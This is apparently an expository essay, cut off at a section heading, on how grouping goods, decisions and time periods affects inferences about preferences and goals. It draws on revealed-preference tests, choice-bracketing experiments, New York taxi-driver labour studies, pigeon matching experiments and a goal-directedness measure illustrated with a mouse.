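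The first shopper violates the axiom because the record lists two goods separately. If we call both of them "accessories", she bought two accessories each day at 2 apiece. With only one good, no purchases can violate the axiom, because one bundle is cheaper than another only if it is smaller.

We could instead treat a rainy-day umbrella and a sunny-day umbrella as different goods. She can't buy a sunny-day umbrella on a rainy day, so she never had a chance to buy one bundle in place of the other. Her record passes because it contains no choice between the two bundles. Similarly, any choices Maurice makes pass if we label each holiday with the one he turned down.

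Labelling the goods by weather is more useful because the labels apply again on later occasions, as "the last piece" of fruit does. If she buys two pairs of sunglasses on the next rainy day, when umbrellas cost 1 and sunglasses cost 2, the record fails again and the weather no longer explains the failure.

### When goods may be grouped

Economists don't record every item a household buys as a separate good, so they need to know when merging goods is harmless. In the 1930s, John Hicks gave one condition that concerns only prices. Economists can treat several goods as one composite commodity if their prices always change in the same proportion.

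Suppose umbrellas cost 2 and sunglasses 1 on one day, and 4 and 2 on another. If we count an umbrella as two units of accessories and a pair of sunglasses as one, a unit costs 1 on the first day and 2 on the second. Every bundle costs the same whether we price it item by item or in units, so the grouped record passes the axiom exactly when the full record does, however much the shopper likes umbrellas. In the original example the relative price goes from 2:1 to 1:2, so Hicks's condition fails and no single price of "accessories" describes what she could have bought.

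The other condition concerns preferences. A group of goods is weakly separable if a person's ranking of the bundles within it doesn't depend on how much she has of anything else. Someone who prefers coffee to tea when she has milk, and tea to coffee when she has none, does not have separable preferences for hot drinks. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, writes the condition with two increasing functions:

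utility = v(u(z), o)

Here z lists the quantities of the goods in the group and o the quantities of all the others. The function u ranks the drinks by themselves, and v combines u(z) with o. If the condition holds, an economist can study a household's choice of drinks using only its spending on drinks. But u(z) may not behave like an ordinary good with a price, because the cost of raising it by one unit can depend on how much the household already spends on drinks.

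If a group of goods is separable, the purchases within it must satisfy the generalised axiom by themselves, which is easy to check. Suppose our shopper also buys bread at 1 a loaf, taking one loaf on the rainy day and four on the sunny day. She spends 5 on the rainy day, when the sunny-day bundle would have cost her 6 (2 for the accessories and 4 for the bread). She couldn't have afforded it, so the circle is gone and the full record passes. The accessory purchases still fail by themselves. If we trust the list of goods, we have to conclude that she values umbrellas and sunglasses differently depending on how much bread she has, when the real cause is the weather, which is not on the list.

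A group of goods can pass this check without being separable. In 1983 the economist Hal Varian gave conditions that do prove separability. To meet them, we have to find a quantity and a price for the group at each purchase. The quantities must fit the group's own record, and the whole record must pass the axiom when a single good with that quantity and price replaces the group's members. This is hard because we have to multiply the quantity by the price, and both are unknown.

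Echenique proved that deciding whether a record fits separable preferences is NP-complete, so the difficulty lies in the problem itself rather than in Varian's method. A fast general method for this problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of others. Nobody has found such a method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a shopping record. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of bundles that the record leaves unranked, and the variable is true or false depending on which bundle is ranked higher. The same pair appears in several places alongside different amounts of other goods, and separability requires the same ranking in all of them. The record then fits separable preferences exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

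Laurens Cherchye, Thomas Demuynck and Bram De Rock had already shown that the problem is hard when there are many goods. Echenique's construction needs only nine goods, the number in Angus Deaton's study of British consumption from 1900 to 1970. The result is about the hardest records of a given size, so a particular household's record may still be easy to test. A computer can test the plain axiom quickly on any record by following the chains of comparisons.

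Testing is also easier under the stronger assumption that preferences are additively separable, meaning that total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each group. The conditions for this are linear, so no two unknowns are multiplied together. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) starts from what a person would buy at every price and income, instead of from a finite list of purchases. Separability then becomes a condition on how her purchases respond to changes in prices and income. Apart from its effect on her purchasing power, a rise in the price of bread must shift her purchases of coffee and tea in the same proportions as a change in income would.

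Economists rarely test the assumption of separability. Echenique points out that they analyse supermarket purchases without the household's other spending, one year without the years around it, and goods without the choice between work and leisure. In each case, they assume that the part they study is separable from the rest.

### What a pass proves

Suppose our shopper has to buy whole items and spend exactly 4. She can choose from three bundles on each day.

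| Rainy day | What it would cost on the sunny day | Sunny day | What it would cost on the rainy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 umbrellas | 2 | 2 pairs of sunglasses | 2 |
| 1 umbrella, 2 pairs of sunglasses | 5 | 2 umbrellas, 1 pair of sunglasses | 5 |
| 4 pairs of sunglasses | 8 | 4 umbrellas | 8 |

There are nine ways to combine a rainy-day bundle with a sunny-day bundle. Only the combination she chose breaks the axiom, since only those two bundles cost 4 or less on the other day. A shopper who picked at random would satisfy the axiom eight times out of nine, so satisfying it is almost no evidence of stable preferences.

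The test has no power if her budget grows enough. Suppose she spends 10 on the sunny day instead of 4. The bundle she could buy then that is cheapest at rainy-day prices is five pairs of sunglasses, which would have cost 5 on the rainy day. She had only 4 that day, so she can't contradict herself. Household records often have this problem, because incomes tend to rise over the years and relative prices may change little.

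Economists therefore report a test's area, which is the share of all possible choices that would pass it. The area here is 8/9. Passing is more impressive when the area is small, and assumptions about groups can reduce the area a great deal. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that, for records with 24 goods, the area is at most 0.73 if the goods form three weakly separable groups of eight. If they form six groups of four, it is at most 0.07. These are upper limits because the full conditions are too hard to compute. With additive separability, the areas are 0.66 for three groups and 0.005 for six.

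A household that passes the test with six groups has therefore done something that random choices would rarely do. A failure is harder to interpret, because the household may have inconsistent preferences or the economist may have grouped the goods wrongly.

The economist also has to group purchases over time. Our shopper's numbers could equally come from a household that buys two packets of coffee one week and two loaves the next, because it still has coffee in the cupboard. If we merge the weeks into one fortnight, the violation disappears, but we also lose the only comparison we had.

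### Two gambles on one sheet of paper

People also group their own decisions, as a taxi driver does when aiming to earn a certain amount each day. Psychologists and economists call this choice bracketing. A broad bracketer considers all the decisions together and chooses the best combination, while a narrow bracketer chooses the best option in each decision as if it were the only one.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 how narrow bracketing can cost people money. They asked people to look at two decisions together and then make both choices:

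- Decision 1: (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
- Decision 2: (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

With these imaginary stakes, 73% chose A and D. Adding A, the sure $240, to D gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Adding C, the sure loss of $750, to B gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. So B and C together are the same as A and D with an extra $10 whatever happens. Everyone who prefers more money to less should prefer B and C, whatever their attitude to risk.

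Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in London, mostly with students, and in a survey of a representative sample of Americans. In London, the small stakes were one hundredth of the original numbers, in pounds. Some people saw the two decisions separately, and others made a single choice from the four combinations, with the amounts already added up.

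| Version | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| London, small stakes, paid | 53 | 28% |
| London, small stakes, imaginary | 44 | 34% |
| London, large stakes, imaginary | 48 | 54% |
| London, small stakes, paid, four combinations | 45 | 0% |
| US survey, large stakes, imaginary | 88 | 66% |
| US survey, large stakes, imaginary, four combinations | 86 | 6% |

The last row for each country shows that few people want A and D once they can see their combined outcomes. Both versions offer the same amounts of money with the same probabilities, so no ordering of the final amounts can explain the difference, but an ordering of the gains and losses within each decision can. Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose, which leads them to choose A in the first decision and D in the second.

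Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that almost any narrow bracketer will fall into this trap for some pair of choices. Gamble D is gamble B with $1,000 taken off every prize. B is worth $250 on average, so someone who takes A gives up $10 on average to avoid B's risk. Yet she takes the risk in D, turning down a sure amount equal to D's average. If she reversed both choices, she would face the same risk and have $10 more. We can set such a trap whenever the amount she would give up to avoid a gamble changes as all its prizes rise or fall by a fixed sum. She is safe only if this amount never changes. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and few of them think it describes people well.

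But not every dominated choice comes from bracketing. In another pair of decisions, people first chose between keeping what they had and taking an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. They then chose between losing $500 for certain and taking an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first gamble and accepting the second is worse by $50 on average than doing the reverse. When the decisions were separate, 53% chose this worse combination, and 38% of another group still chose it from a list of all four combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they have no good explanation.

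They estimate that people make about 89% of the survey's decisions narrowly. To get this figure, they assume that everyone has the same preferences about money, which is plainly false. A cruder calculation avoids this assumption. Two groups in the survey faced the same sixteen combinations of choices, but with the decisions grouped differently. Broad bracketers should choose the same way in both groups. They could therefore account for at most 33% of the choices, however much their preferences vary, as long as they prefer more money. People who solved three mathematical problems correctly chose dominated combinations only slightly less often than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

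### Inferring how people group decisions

Someone's answers to Tversky and Kahneman's problem can rule out broad bracketing but not narrow bracketing. A narrow bracketer could like or dislike risk in each decision, so all four combinations of choices fit. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed an experiment whose results can count against either kind of bracketing.

In Ellis and Freeman's setup, each decision has one or two parts, and only the total across the parts matters. The test for broad bracketing adds up what a person chose in the parts of each decision and treats the sum as one choice from all the totals she could have reached. The test for narrow bracketing treats each part as a separate choice. Both tests then apply the strong axiom of revealed preference, a version of the generalised axiom for people who are never indifferent. Ellis and Freeman prove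 that a person's choices fit broad bracketing exactly when they pass the first test, and narrow bracketing exactly when they pass the second.

They ran three experiments with students at two Canadian universities' laboratories in 2019 and 2020. Each person made five decisions on paper, knew how many parts each decision had, and first answered a quiz about adding up the parts. One decision, picked at random, determined the payment. In the risk experiment, people divided tokens between two assets, one of which paid on a die roll of 1 to 3 and the other on 4 to 6. In the social experiment, they divided money between two strangers. In the shopping experiment, they bought imaginary apples and oranges and received this many dollars:

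payment = 2/5 × (√apples + √oranges)²

The payment rewards variety. A shopping decision with two parts shows how the two kinds of bracketer differ. In the first part, a person has 8 tokens, and apples cost 2 tokens each and oranges cost 1. In the second part, she has 24 tokens, and both fruits cost 2.

| | First part | Second part | Total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketer | 1 apple, 6 oranges | 6 apples, 6 oranges | 7 apples, 12 oranges | $14.93 |
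| Broad bracketer | 8 oranges | 10 apples, 2 oranges | 10 apples, 10 oranges | $16.00 |

The narrow bracketer buys a good mixture of apples and oranges in each part, while the broad bracketer buys only oranges in the part where they are cheap and gets her apples in the other.

Few people matched either pattern perfectly, so Ellis and Freeman also counted those who came close. The next table includes people with up to two errors, where one error is a move of one line on the answer sheet, such as shifting a single token.

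| Experiment | People | Fit narrow bracketing | Fit broad bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 99 | 43 | 0 |
| Social | 102 | 44 | 10 |
| Shopping | 101 | 40 | 15 |

The first two tests assume that people treat the two halves of the die, or the two strangers, alike. This assumption gives them far more power than the test of the umbrella shopper. There were 63,468,735 ways to complete the risk or social experiment, and only 606 of them fit narrow bracketing with up to two errors. Someone choosing at random would pass about once in 100,000 attempts. So the 43 people who passed in the risk experiment are strong evidence that narrow bracketing describes some people well.

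Roughly half the people in each experiment still fit neither pattern. Some of them might bracket partly, by maximising a mixture:

α × (sum of the utilities of the parts) + (1 − α) × (utility of the total)

A fully narrow bracketer has an α of 1 and a fully broad one an α of 0. This model fits more people, but it would also fit more people who chose at random, about one in a hundred in the first two experiments. Ellis and Freeman therefore scored each model by the errors it avoided, minus a penalty for the range of behaviour it allowed. On this measure, narrow bracketing best describes 74% of people, broad bracketing 13% and intermediate cases 6%. In the shopping experiment, nobody's choices were best described by an α between 0.25 and 0.71, so people seem to differ in kind more than in degree.

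Some people bracket narrowly even after looking at both parts of a decision. In online versions of the experiments, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to examine both parts before choosing. More people did so, but the share of broad bracketers hardly rose. About a quarter of the narrow bracketers in one version had seen everything they needed to bracket broadly. In the shopping version, a similar share had used a calculator to work out the payment for a total they could reach only by combining the parts. Rabin and Weizsäcker's list of four combinations probably worked better because it showed people the parts already combined.

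The grouping also affects which goals we attribute to people. In one part of the social experiment, people divided $16 between the two strangers, giving one an average of $6.80 and the other $9.20. From these averages, they seem not to care much about equality. But the narrow bracketers divided the money nearly equally, giving $7.75 and $8.25 on average. The broad bracketers' choices looked least fair in this part, because they all gave $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other. In the other part of the same decision, however, they gave nothing to the first stranger and $12 to the second, so each stranger ended up with $14.

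Attitudes to risk raise the same problem. A colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson turned down a single bet but offered to take a hundred of them. If the colleague maximised expected utility over total wealth and would refuse the single bet however rich or poor he was, he should have refused the hundred as well. Turning down a small favourable bet is a sign of extreme caution in a broad bracketer, who considers the bet as a tiny change to his total wealth, but of only mild caution in a narrow bracketer, who considers the bet on its own.

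Household receipts can mislead us in the same way. Ellis and Freeman compare the parts of a decision to the shops a household visits before it eats what it bought. Suppose the two parts of the apples-and-oranges decision are two shops. The narrow bracketer comes home with 7 apples and 12 oranges. For the same money, she could have had 7 apples and 13 oranges by buying 8 oranges at the first shop and 7 apples and 5 oranges at the second. An economist who adds up the week's receipts will find that she passed up a free orange, which no preference for more fruit can explain. An economist who tests each receipt separately will find that each purchase was the best the shopper could have made at that shop.

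## Taxi drivers and pigeons: the period over which a goal is judged

A taxi driver who goes home as soon as he has earned $240 treats each day as a separate decision, much as a narrow bracketer treats each gamble. Someone who watches one shift will see him meet his goal, but an economist who adds up a year of his shifts may conclude that he is bad at earning money.

Suppose the driver makes $40 an hour on a good day and $20 an hour on a bad one. The table compares stopping at his daily target with two other ways of working the same number of hours.

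| Plan | Good day | Bad day | Total hours | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $240 | 6 hours | 12 hours | 18 | $480 |
| Work the same hours every day | 9 hours | 9 hours | 18 | $540 |
| Work longer on good days | 12 hours | 6 hours | 18 | $600 |

With the target, he goes home early when an hour pays most and keeps driving when it pays least. If he wanted only $480 from the two days, he could earn it in 12 hours on the good day and take the bad day off.

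In the standard economic theory of working hours, a driver judges his income over a long period, such as a year. One day's takings hardly change his yearly income, so he can decide hour by hour whether the next hour's pay is worth the effort. If he would drive a sixth hour for $20 but a twelfth only for $40, he works 12 hours on the good day and 6 on the bad one. A driver who plans for the year may therefore work the same shifts as one who considers only the next hour, while a driver with a daily target works different shifts.

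Economists test this with the wage elasticity of hours, which is roughly the percentage by which hours change when hourly pay rises by 1%. The standard theory predicts a positive elasticity when the rise is temporary. If a driver works to a fixed target, the elasticity is −1, because his hours equal the target divided by his hourly pay.

### New York's cab drivers

Many New York cab drivers lease a taxi for a 12-hour shift, keep the fares and stop when they like. *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) examined three samples of their shifts. Hourly earnings on one day did not predict earnings on the next, so a day of high or low pay was a temporary change of the kind the theory describes. The elasticity of hours worked with respect to hourly earnings was significantly negative in two of the samples. Among inexperienced drivers it averaged about −1,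 as expected if they worked to a daily earnings target.

Hourly pay in such records is the day's income divided by the day's hours, so an error in the hours also distorts the pay. If a driver earns $240 in 8 hours but his trip sheet shows 10, he seems to have worked longer for lower pay. Camerer and colleagues dealt with this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day to estimate what he could have made. The economist Henry Farber objected that some events affect everyone's pay and hours together. A snowstorm might raise hourly earnings but also make driving unpleasant, so that drivers went home early even if they had no income target. Farber also disputed that hourly pay stays roughly constant within a day. If it varies, a shift's average is not a wage that the driver could have responded to.

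In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber examined whether drivers stop or carry on after each trip. If a driver has a daily target, his chance of stopping should depend on the money he has made so far. If he judges his income over a longer period, that chance should depend mainly on the hours he has worked. Thakral and Tô later calculated that Farber's estimates imply a driver with 10% more in takings was 1.2% more likely to stop, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

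Farber's next study, *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), allowed each driver's target to change from day to day. The estimated targets varied widely, and most shifts ended before the driver reached the target. The targets are therefore of little help in predicting when a driver will stop.

Electronic meters later gave researchers a record of every trip in the city. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, used five years of these records and based most of the analysis on a random sample of 8,802 drivers. Drivers usually worked longer when hourly pay was higher, whether or not they could have expected the rise. New drivers who responded less to pay were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed came to respond more. However, Thakral and Tô report that about a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers in Farber's study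 had negative elasticities, meaning they worked less when hourly pay was higher.

Farber found 7.1% fewer taxis on the streets in rainy hours. Those that were out spent 4.8% more time with passengers, but traffic was slower, so they covered fewer paid miles and earned the same per hour as in dry weather. Drivers therefore could not have been reaching their income targets sooner and going home early, which is a popular explanation of why taxis are scarce in the rain. Farber thinks some of them stop because driving in the rain is unpleasant and pays nothing extra.

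### Targets that move

A target doesn't have to be a fixed sum that a driver insists on reaching. In the model that Farber tests, a driver simply cares more about each dollar below the target than about each dollar above it. With Y for income, T for the target, h for hours and α for the strength of the target, a simple version is:

- below the target, utility = (1 + α)(Y − T) − cost of working h hours
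- above the target, utility = (1 − α)(Y − T) − cost of working h hours

Suppose T is $240, α is 1/3 and the cost is 1.6h², so that each extra hour is more tiring than the one before. The driver works until the added cost of another hour would be more than that hour is worth to him. This gives the following shifts.

| Hourly pay | Hours worked | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 8.3 | $167 |
| $24 | 10 | $240 |
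| $30 | 8 | $240 |
| $40 | 8.3 | $333 |

The driver stops at exactly $240 only when hourly pay is between about $24 and $34. Outside this range, he works longer when pay is higher, as the standard theory predicts. An economist who compared days at $24 an hour with days at $30 an hour would conclude that he had a daily target. If the economist had only the days at $20 and $40 an hour, the driver's hours would seem not to depend on pay.

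Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that a person's target is whatever they have recently come to expect. If a driver knows that Friday nights are busy, he expects to earn more and his target is higher, so he works longer on Fridays. Only surprises can then make him go home early. Farber estimated that the hour, the day, the season and changes in the official fares account for about seven eighths of the variation in hourly earnings, which leaves about one eighth that could surprise a driver.

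Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, asked how quickly such expectations change during a shift. They used every trip in 2013, about 170 million, and compared drivers who had worked for the same time and finished a trip in the same neighbourhood, at the same hour and in similar weather. A driver who had worked eight and a half hours had a 13% chance of stopping after any given trip. If he had earned 10% more than usual by then, about $26, he was 3% more likely to stop, an increase of less than half a percentage point.

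The effect depended on when he had earned the extra money.

| When the extra 10% came | Increase in the chance of stopping after 8.5 hours |
|---|---|
| Hours 1 to 4 | Little or none |
| Hour 5 | 3.6% |
| Hour 6 | 4.9% |
| Hour 7 | 7.9% |
| Hour 8 | 10.2% |

A fixed daily target can't produce this pattern, because $26 counts equally towards $240 whether it comes in the morning or the afternoon. The standard theory doesn't easily explain the last few rows, since $26 barely changes a year's income whenever it comes. Thakral and Tô propose that the driver's target moves towards what he is earning. They estimate that the target adjusts for about 40% of a surprise in earnings within an hour and 90% within four hours. If he makes $50 more than he expected in one hour, he feels $50 ahead at first, $30 ahead an hour later and $5 ahead after four hours.

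### Is there a target at all?

Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, argue that drivers who plan ahead and have no target would leave the same records as drivers who have one. They found that drivers take more breaks as a shift goes on. Suppose every driver makes $30 an hour for the first eight hours and, because of the extra breaks, $20 an hour after that. A driver who stops after eight hours averages $30 an hour, and one who stops after ten averages $28. Longer shifts then have lower average hourly pay, even though no driver has changed his hours because of his pay.

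They explain the effect of recent earnings by geography. A long trip from Manhattan to Queens or the Bronx brings in a large fare but leaves the driver where passengers are scarce. He can expect to earn little in the next hour, so it makes sense to stop. Buchholz and colleagues fitted a model of such drivers to 28 million trips from the summer of 2012. In shifts simulated from the model, the drivers also seemed to have negative elasticities and to be influenced most by recent earnings.

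Thakral and Tô had tried to allow for this by comparing trips that ended in the same neighbourhood. This comparison reduced the effect of earnings in the eighth hour from 16.5% to 10.2%, so location explains part of the pattern. They also found that, after allowing for time and weather, a good hour is usually followed by another, which should make a driver more willing to continue. Buchholz and colleagues find the opposite after long trips. Both findings could be right if busy hours tend to follow one another and a trip to the Bronx is an exception.

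Camerer and colleagues concluded that New York drivers were probably working to daily targets. The three later studies that used electronic trip records do not support the idea that drivers in general work to a fixed daily sum. Thakral and Tô attribute the effect of recent earnings to a target that adjusts, and Buchholz and colleagues to what drivers expect to earn next. The simulation shows that we don't need a target to explain the records, but drivers could still have one. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary drivers' earnings in particular hours without changing their prospects for the rest of the shift.

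Evidence from Kenya suggests that some people do work towards a daily amount. *The Daily Grind*, a study of bicycle-taxi drivers who kept logbooks of their passengers, found that they worked more on days when they needed cash, and that their chance of quitting jumped once they had earned what they needed that day. But when the researchers gave some of them money at random, they didn't work any less. If a driver's goal were to have enough cash by evening, a gift should have counted towards it. The drivers seem to have wanted to earn the money, which is a different goal even if the amount is the same. A driver may also soon get used to a gift and adjust his target, as Thakral and Tô point out about experiments with morning windfalls.

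### Pigeons with two keys

Psychologists can control a pigeon's rewards more closely than economists can control a taxi driver's earnings. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement* (1961), the psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave three hungry pigeons a choice between a red key and a white key. Occasionally, a peck on one of the keys gave the bird four seconds' access to grain.

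Each key had its own timer, which made food available at irregular intervals. The food then stayed available until the pigeon pecked that key. The average interval might be 1.8 minutes on one key and 9 minutes on the other, or 3 minutes on both. Herrnstein always chose pairs that together offered food once every 1.5 minutes on average. A session lasted 60 feedings, or about an hour and a half. After a pigeon switched keys, it could not get food for the next 1.5 seconds, so it gained nothing by simply alternating.

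The pigeons divided their pecks between the keys in nearly the same proportion as the food they got from them. This is the matching law:

B₁ ÷ (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ ÷ (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of feedings from them. With average intervals of 1.8 and 9 minutes, the keys provide about 33.3 and 6.7 feedings an hour. The richer key supplies 33.3 ÷ 40, or 83%, of the food, so the pigeon should make about 2,500 of 3,000 pecks on that key. Herrnstein's results were within about 8 percentage points of the law.

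The law held only with the delay after switching. Without it, two pigeons that got about 66% of their food from one key made only 50% and 56% of their pecks there. Even with careful procedures, animals often divide their responses more evenly than the law predicts, as the rats did in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* (2005).

Herrnstein didn't conclude that the pigeons were comparing the keys, because a bird could match while ignoring the other key if it pecked each key at a rate proportional to the food from that key. But he recognised a problem with this explanation: animals with only one key don't peck in simple proportion to their food. Later researchers tried to explain matching by what the pigeon might be maximising, and over what period.

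### The next peck, the better key or the whole session

The shortest period is a single peck. In the 1960s, the psychologist Charles Shimp proposed that a pigeon always pecks the key more likely to deliver food at that moment. This can produce matching because once food becomes available on a key, it stays available until the bird pecks there. This example assumes one peck a second and no delay after switching. Each second, the chance that food becomes available is about 1 in 108 on the richer key and 1 in 540 on the poorer key. One second after the pigeon's last peck on the richer key, the chance that food is available there is about 5 in 540. If it hasn't pecked the poorer key for six seconds, the chance there is about 6 in 540, so it should switch. The best sequence is four or five pecks on the richer key and then one on the poorer, which puts 80% to 83% of its pecks on the richer key.

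Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed a process that works over somewhat longer periods. They called it melioration, which means making things better. The pigeon compares the local rate of food on each key, defined as the food it has obtained there divided by the time it has spent there, and shifts towards the key with the higher rate. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* (2016) gives the formal version:

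change in the share of choices going to key 1 = f(local rate on key 1 − local rate on key 2)

The function f is 0 when the two rates are equal, and increases with the difference between them. Suppose the pigeon begins by spending half of each hour on each key, and switches often enough to collect nearly all the food. It gets 33.3 feedings in 30 minutes on the richer key, or 1.11 a minute, and 6.7 in 30 minutes on the poorer key, or 0.22 a minute, so it shifts time to the richer key. When it reaches 50 minutes there and 10 minutes on the other, both keys yield about 0.67 feedings a minute, and it has no reason to shift more. It then spends 83% of its time on the richer key, as the matching law predicts.

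The pigeon might also be maximising its food over the whole session. A pigeon with that goal should visit both keys, because it would lose 6.7 feedings an hour if it never visited the poorer one. But as long as it visits both fairly often, it gets nearly all the food however it divides its time. A pigeon that matches is doing about as well as it can, so its total food gives us little reason to prefer one explanation to another.

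If a pigeon always chooses the key more likely to deliver food next, it should become more likely to switch the longer it has stayed on the richer key. John Nevin tested this in 1969 by giving pigeons a series of separate choices. The pigeons divided their choices roughly in proportion to the food each key provided, but they did not become more likely to switch as a run on one key grew longer. So pigeons can match their choices to the food without always choosing the key more likely to deliver it next.

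Vaughan designed an experiment in 1981 to separate melioration from maximising over the session. The rate of feeding from each key depended on how the pigeon had recently divided its time between the keys. The table gives a simplified version with invented figures, in feedings per hour.

| Share of time on the right key | Rate while on the left key | Rate while on the right key | Total per hour of the session |
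|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Half | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Almost all | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The right key always gives 20 more feedings an hour than the left, but the more the pigeon uses it, the fewer feedings both keys give. A pigeon that maximised its food over the session would stay on the left and get 60 feedings an hour. One that meliorates, moving towards the key with the higher local rate, ends up on the right with 20. In Vaughan's experiment, the pigeons meliorated even when this reduced their total food.

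Melioration does not specify the period over which the pigeon calculates the local rates. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) notes this and simulates melioration with windows of 15, 30 and 60 units of time. A longer window would not turn melioration into maximising over the session. In the table, a pigeon that averaged its food over a whole session would still find that the right key gave 20 more feedings an hour. To do better, it would have to notice how its own choices affect how much food both keys give.

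In a simpler task, pigeons also get less food than they could. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (2016) describes a design in which the bird chooses between two keys. The left key is followed by a red light 20% of the time and a blue light the other 80%. Food always follows red and never follows blue. The right key is followed by a green or a yellow light, and food comes half the time after either. In 100 choices, the left key gives 20 feedings and the right key gives 50, yet pigeons often prefer the left. *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (2017) reports that, in a similar task, birds earned an average of 51 rewards on their free choices over the last five sessions with informative signals and 92 without them.

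These results count against the idea that pigeons maximise food over the session. They are also hard to square with melioration, since the right key yields more food per choice. A pigeon might be comparing the red light, which is always followed by food, with the green and yellow lights, which are followed by food half the time, and giving little weight to how rarely red appears. Its choice then makes sense if we judge it by the best signal it can lead to rather than by the average amount of food it yields.

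### Single acts or extended activities

These explanations belong to a longer dispute in behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how behaviour depends on its consequences. Researchers who take a molecular view regard behaviour as a series of separate acts, such as pecks, and explain each by what happens just before and after it. They expect the matching law to follow from many of these small events. Those who take a molar view start from totals and rates over longer periods. They regard the matching law as a relation between rates, which can't be defined for a single peck.

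William Baum, a leading defender of the molar view, later developed it into a "multiscale" view. He argues that behaviour consists of activities that take time, and that each activity is made up of shorter activities and belongs to longer ones. A cab driver's trip to the airport with a passenger includes joining the motorway and finding the right terminal. The trip is also part of a shift, which is part of earning a living. A pigeon's session includes visits to each key, and a visit includes pecking and looking around. Even a peck takes time and has parts, since the bird moves its head forward, strikes the key and draws back.

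If Baum is right, researchers should choose a timescale that suits their question, because neither the peck nor the session is the proper unit of behaviour. It takes an hour or more to see how a pigeon divides its time between the keys, but only a few seconds to see what it does just after eating. Goals also cover different periods. "Earn $240 today" covers one shift, while "support a family" covers years of shifts. A driver who goes home early to look after a sick child fails at the first goal but may still achieve the second.

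Critics with a molecular view object that measuring behaviour over a long period can hide the mechanism behind it. Suppose one pigeon repeatedly spends five seconds on the richer key and one second on the poorer, while another spends fifty seconds and then ten. Both spend 83% of their time on the richer key, though they have different habits and may be responding to different things. Similarly, an economist who has only the hours and average pay for each taxi shift may see evidence of a daily target, when the real cause could be the breaks that drivers take late in the shift.

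Baum replies that the multiscale view covers short periods as well as long ones. When two records have the same totals, we can look at the shorter activities within them. In experiments with two keys, Baum and colleagues found that pigeons often settle on the richer key and make only brief visits to the poorer one, a pattern that the totals do not show. On this view, the pattern is behaviour on a shorter scale and is no more fundamental than the totals. Baum also rejects the assumption that the cause of an act must come immediately before it. How much food each key has given over the past hour can help explain what a pigeon is doing now, even if nothing happened in the last second.

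This answers the complaint about lost detail well, because anyone with a full record can divide it into shorter periods. It is less satisfying to someone who wants to know what happens inside the pigeon when it switches keys. The past hour's food can affect the bird's next peck only if the bird carries some trace of it, and a description of its behaviour on any scale does not identify that trace.

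## A mouse and its cheese: which goal does the behaviour show?

When several goals fit the same behaviour, we can compare them by how well each one predicts it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) based a measure on this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is how much better than chance we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it maximises a given utility function.

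Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a small maze. On each trial there is cheese at the left end or the right end, with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which. Suppose it goes left in 90% of trials with cheese on the left, and right in 90% of trials with cheese on the right.

### Scoring the mouse

We first need a candidate utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. An agent that maximised this perfectly would never go the wrong way, so a single mistake would refute the hypothesis. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. With a single choice, this policy has the form

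probability of an action = e^(β × its expected utility) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all the actions)

If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably the mouse picks the better action. We choose the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour, which here is about 1.1. The formula then gives a 90% chance that the mouse goes to the cheese.

The score compares this prediction with a coin toss:

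score = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of the hypothesis. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 18 trials out of 20, the score is about 10.6 bits. That record is about 1,600 times as probable if the mouse is after the cheese and goes to it 90% of the time as it would be if the mouse chose by coin toss.

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, one that always finds it scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. An agent that makes several decisions in a row can score more, because each decision adds evidence. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, since it is just as unlikely to do that by accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can make the scores for worse-than-random performance negative.

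Doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, as it should when the unit of utility is arbitrary. The score is always 0 for a utility that the agent's choices can't affect.

### "Cheese" and "this cheddar"

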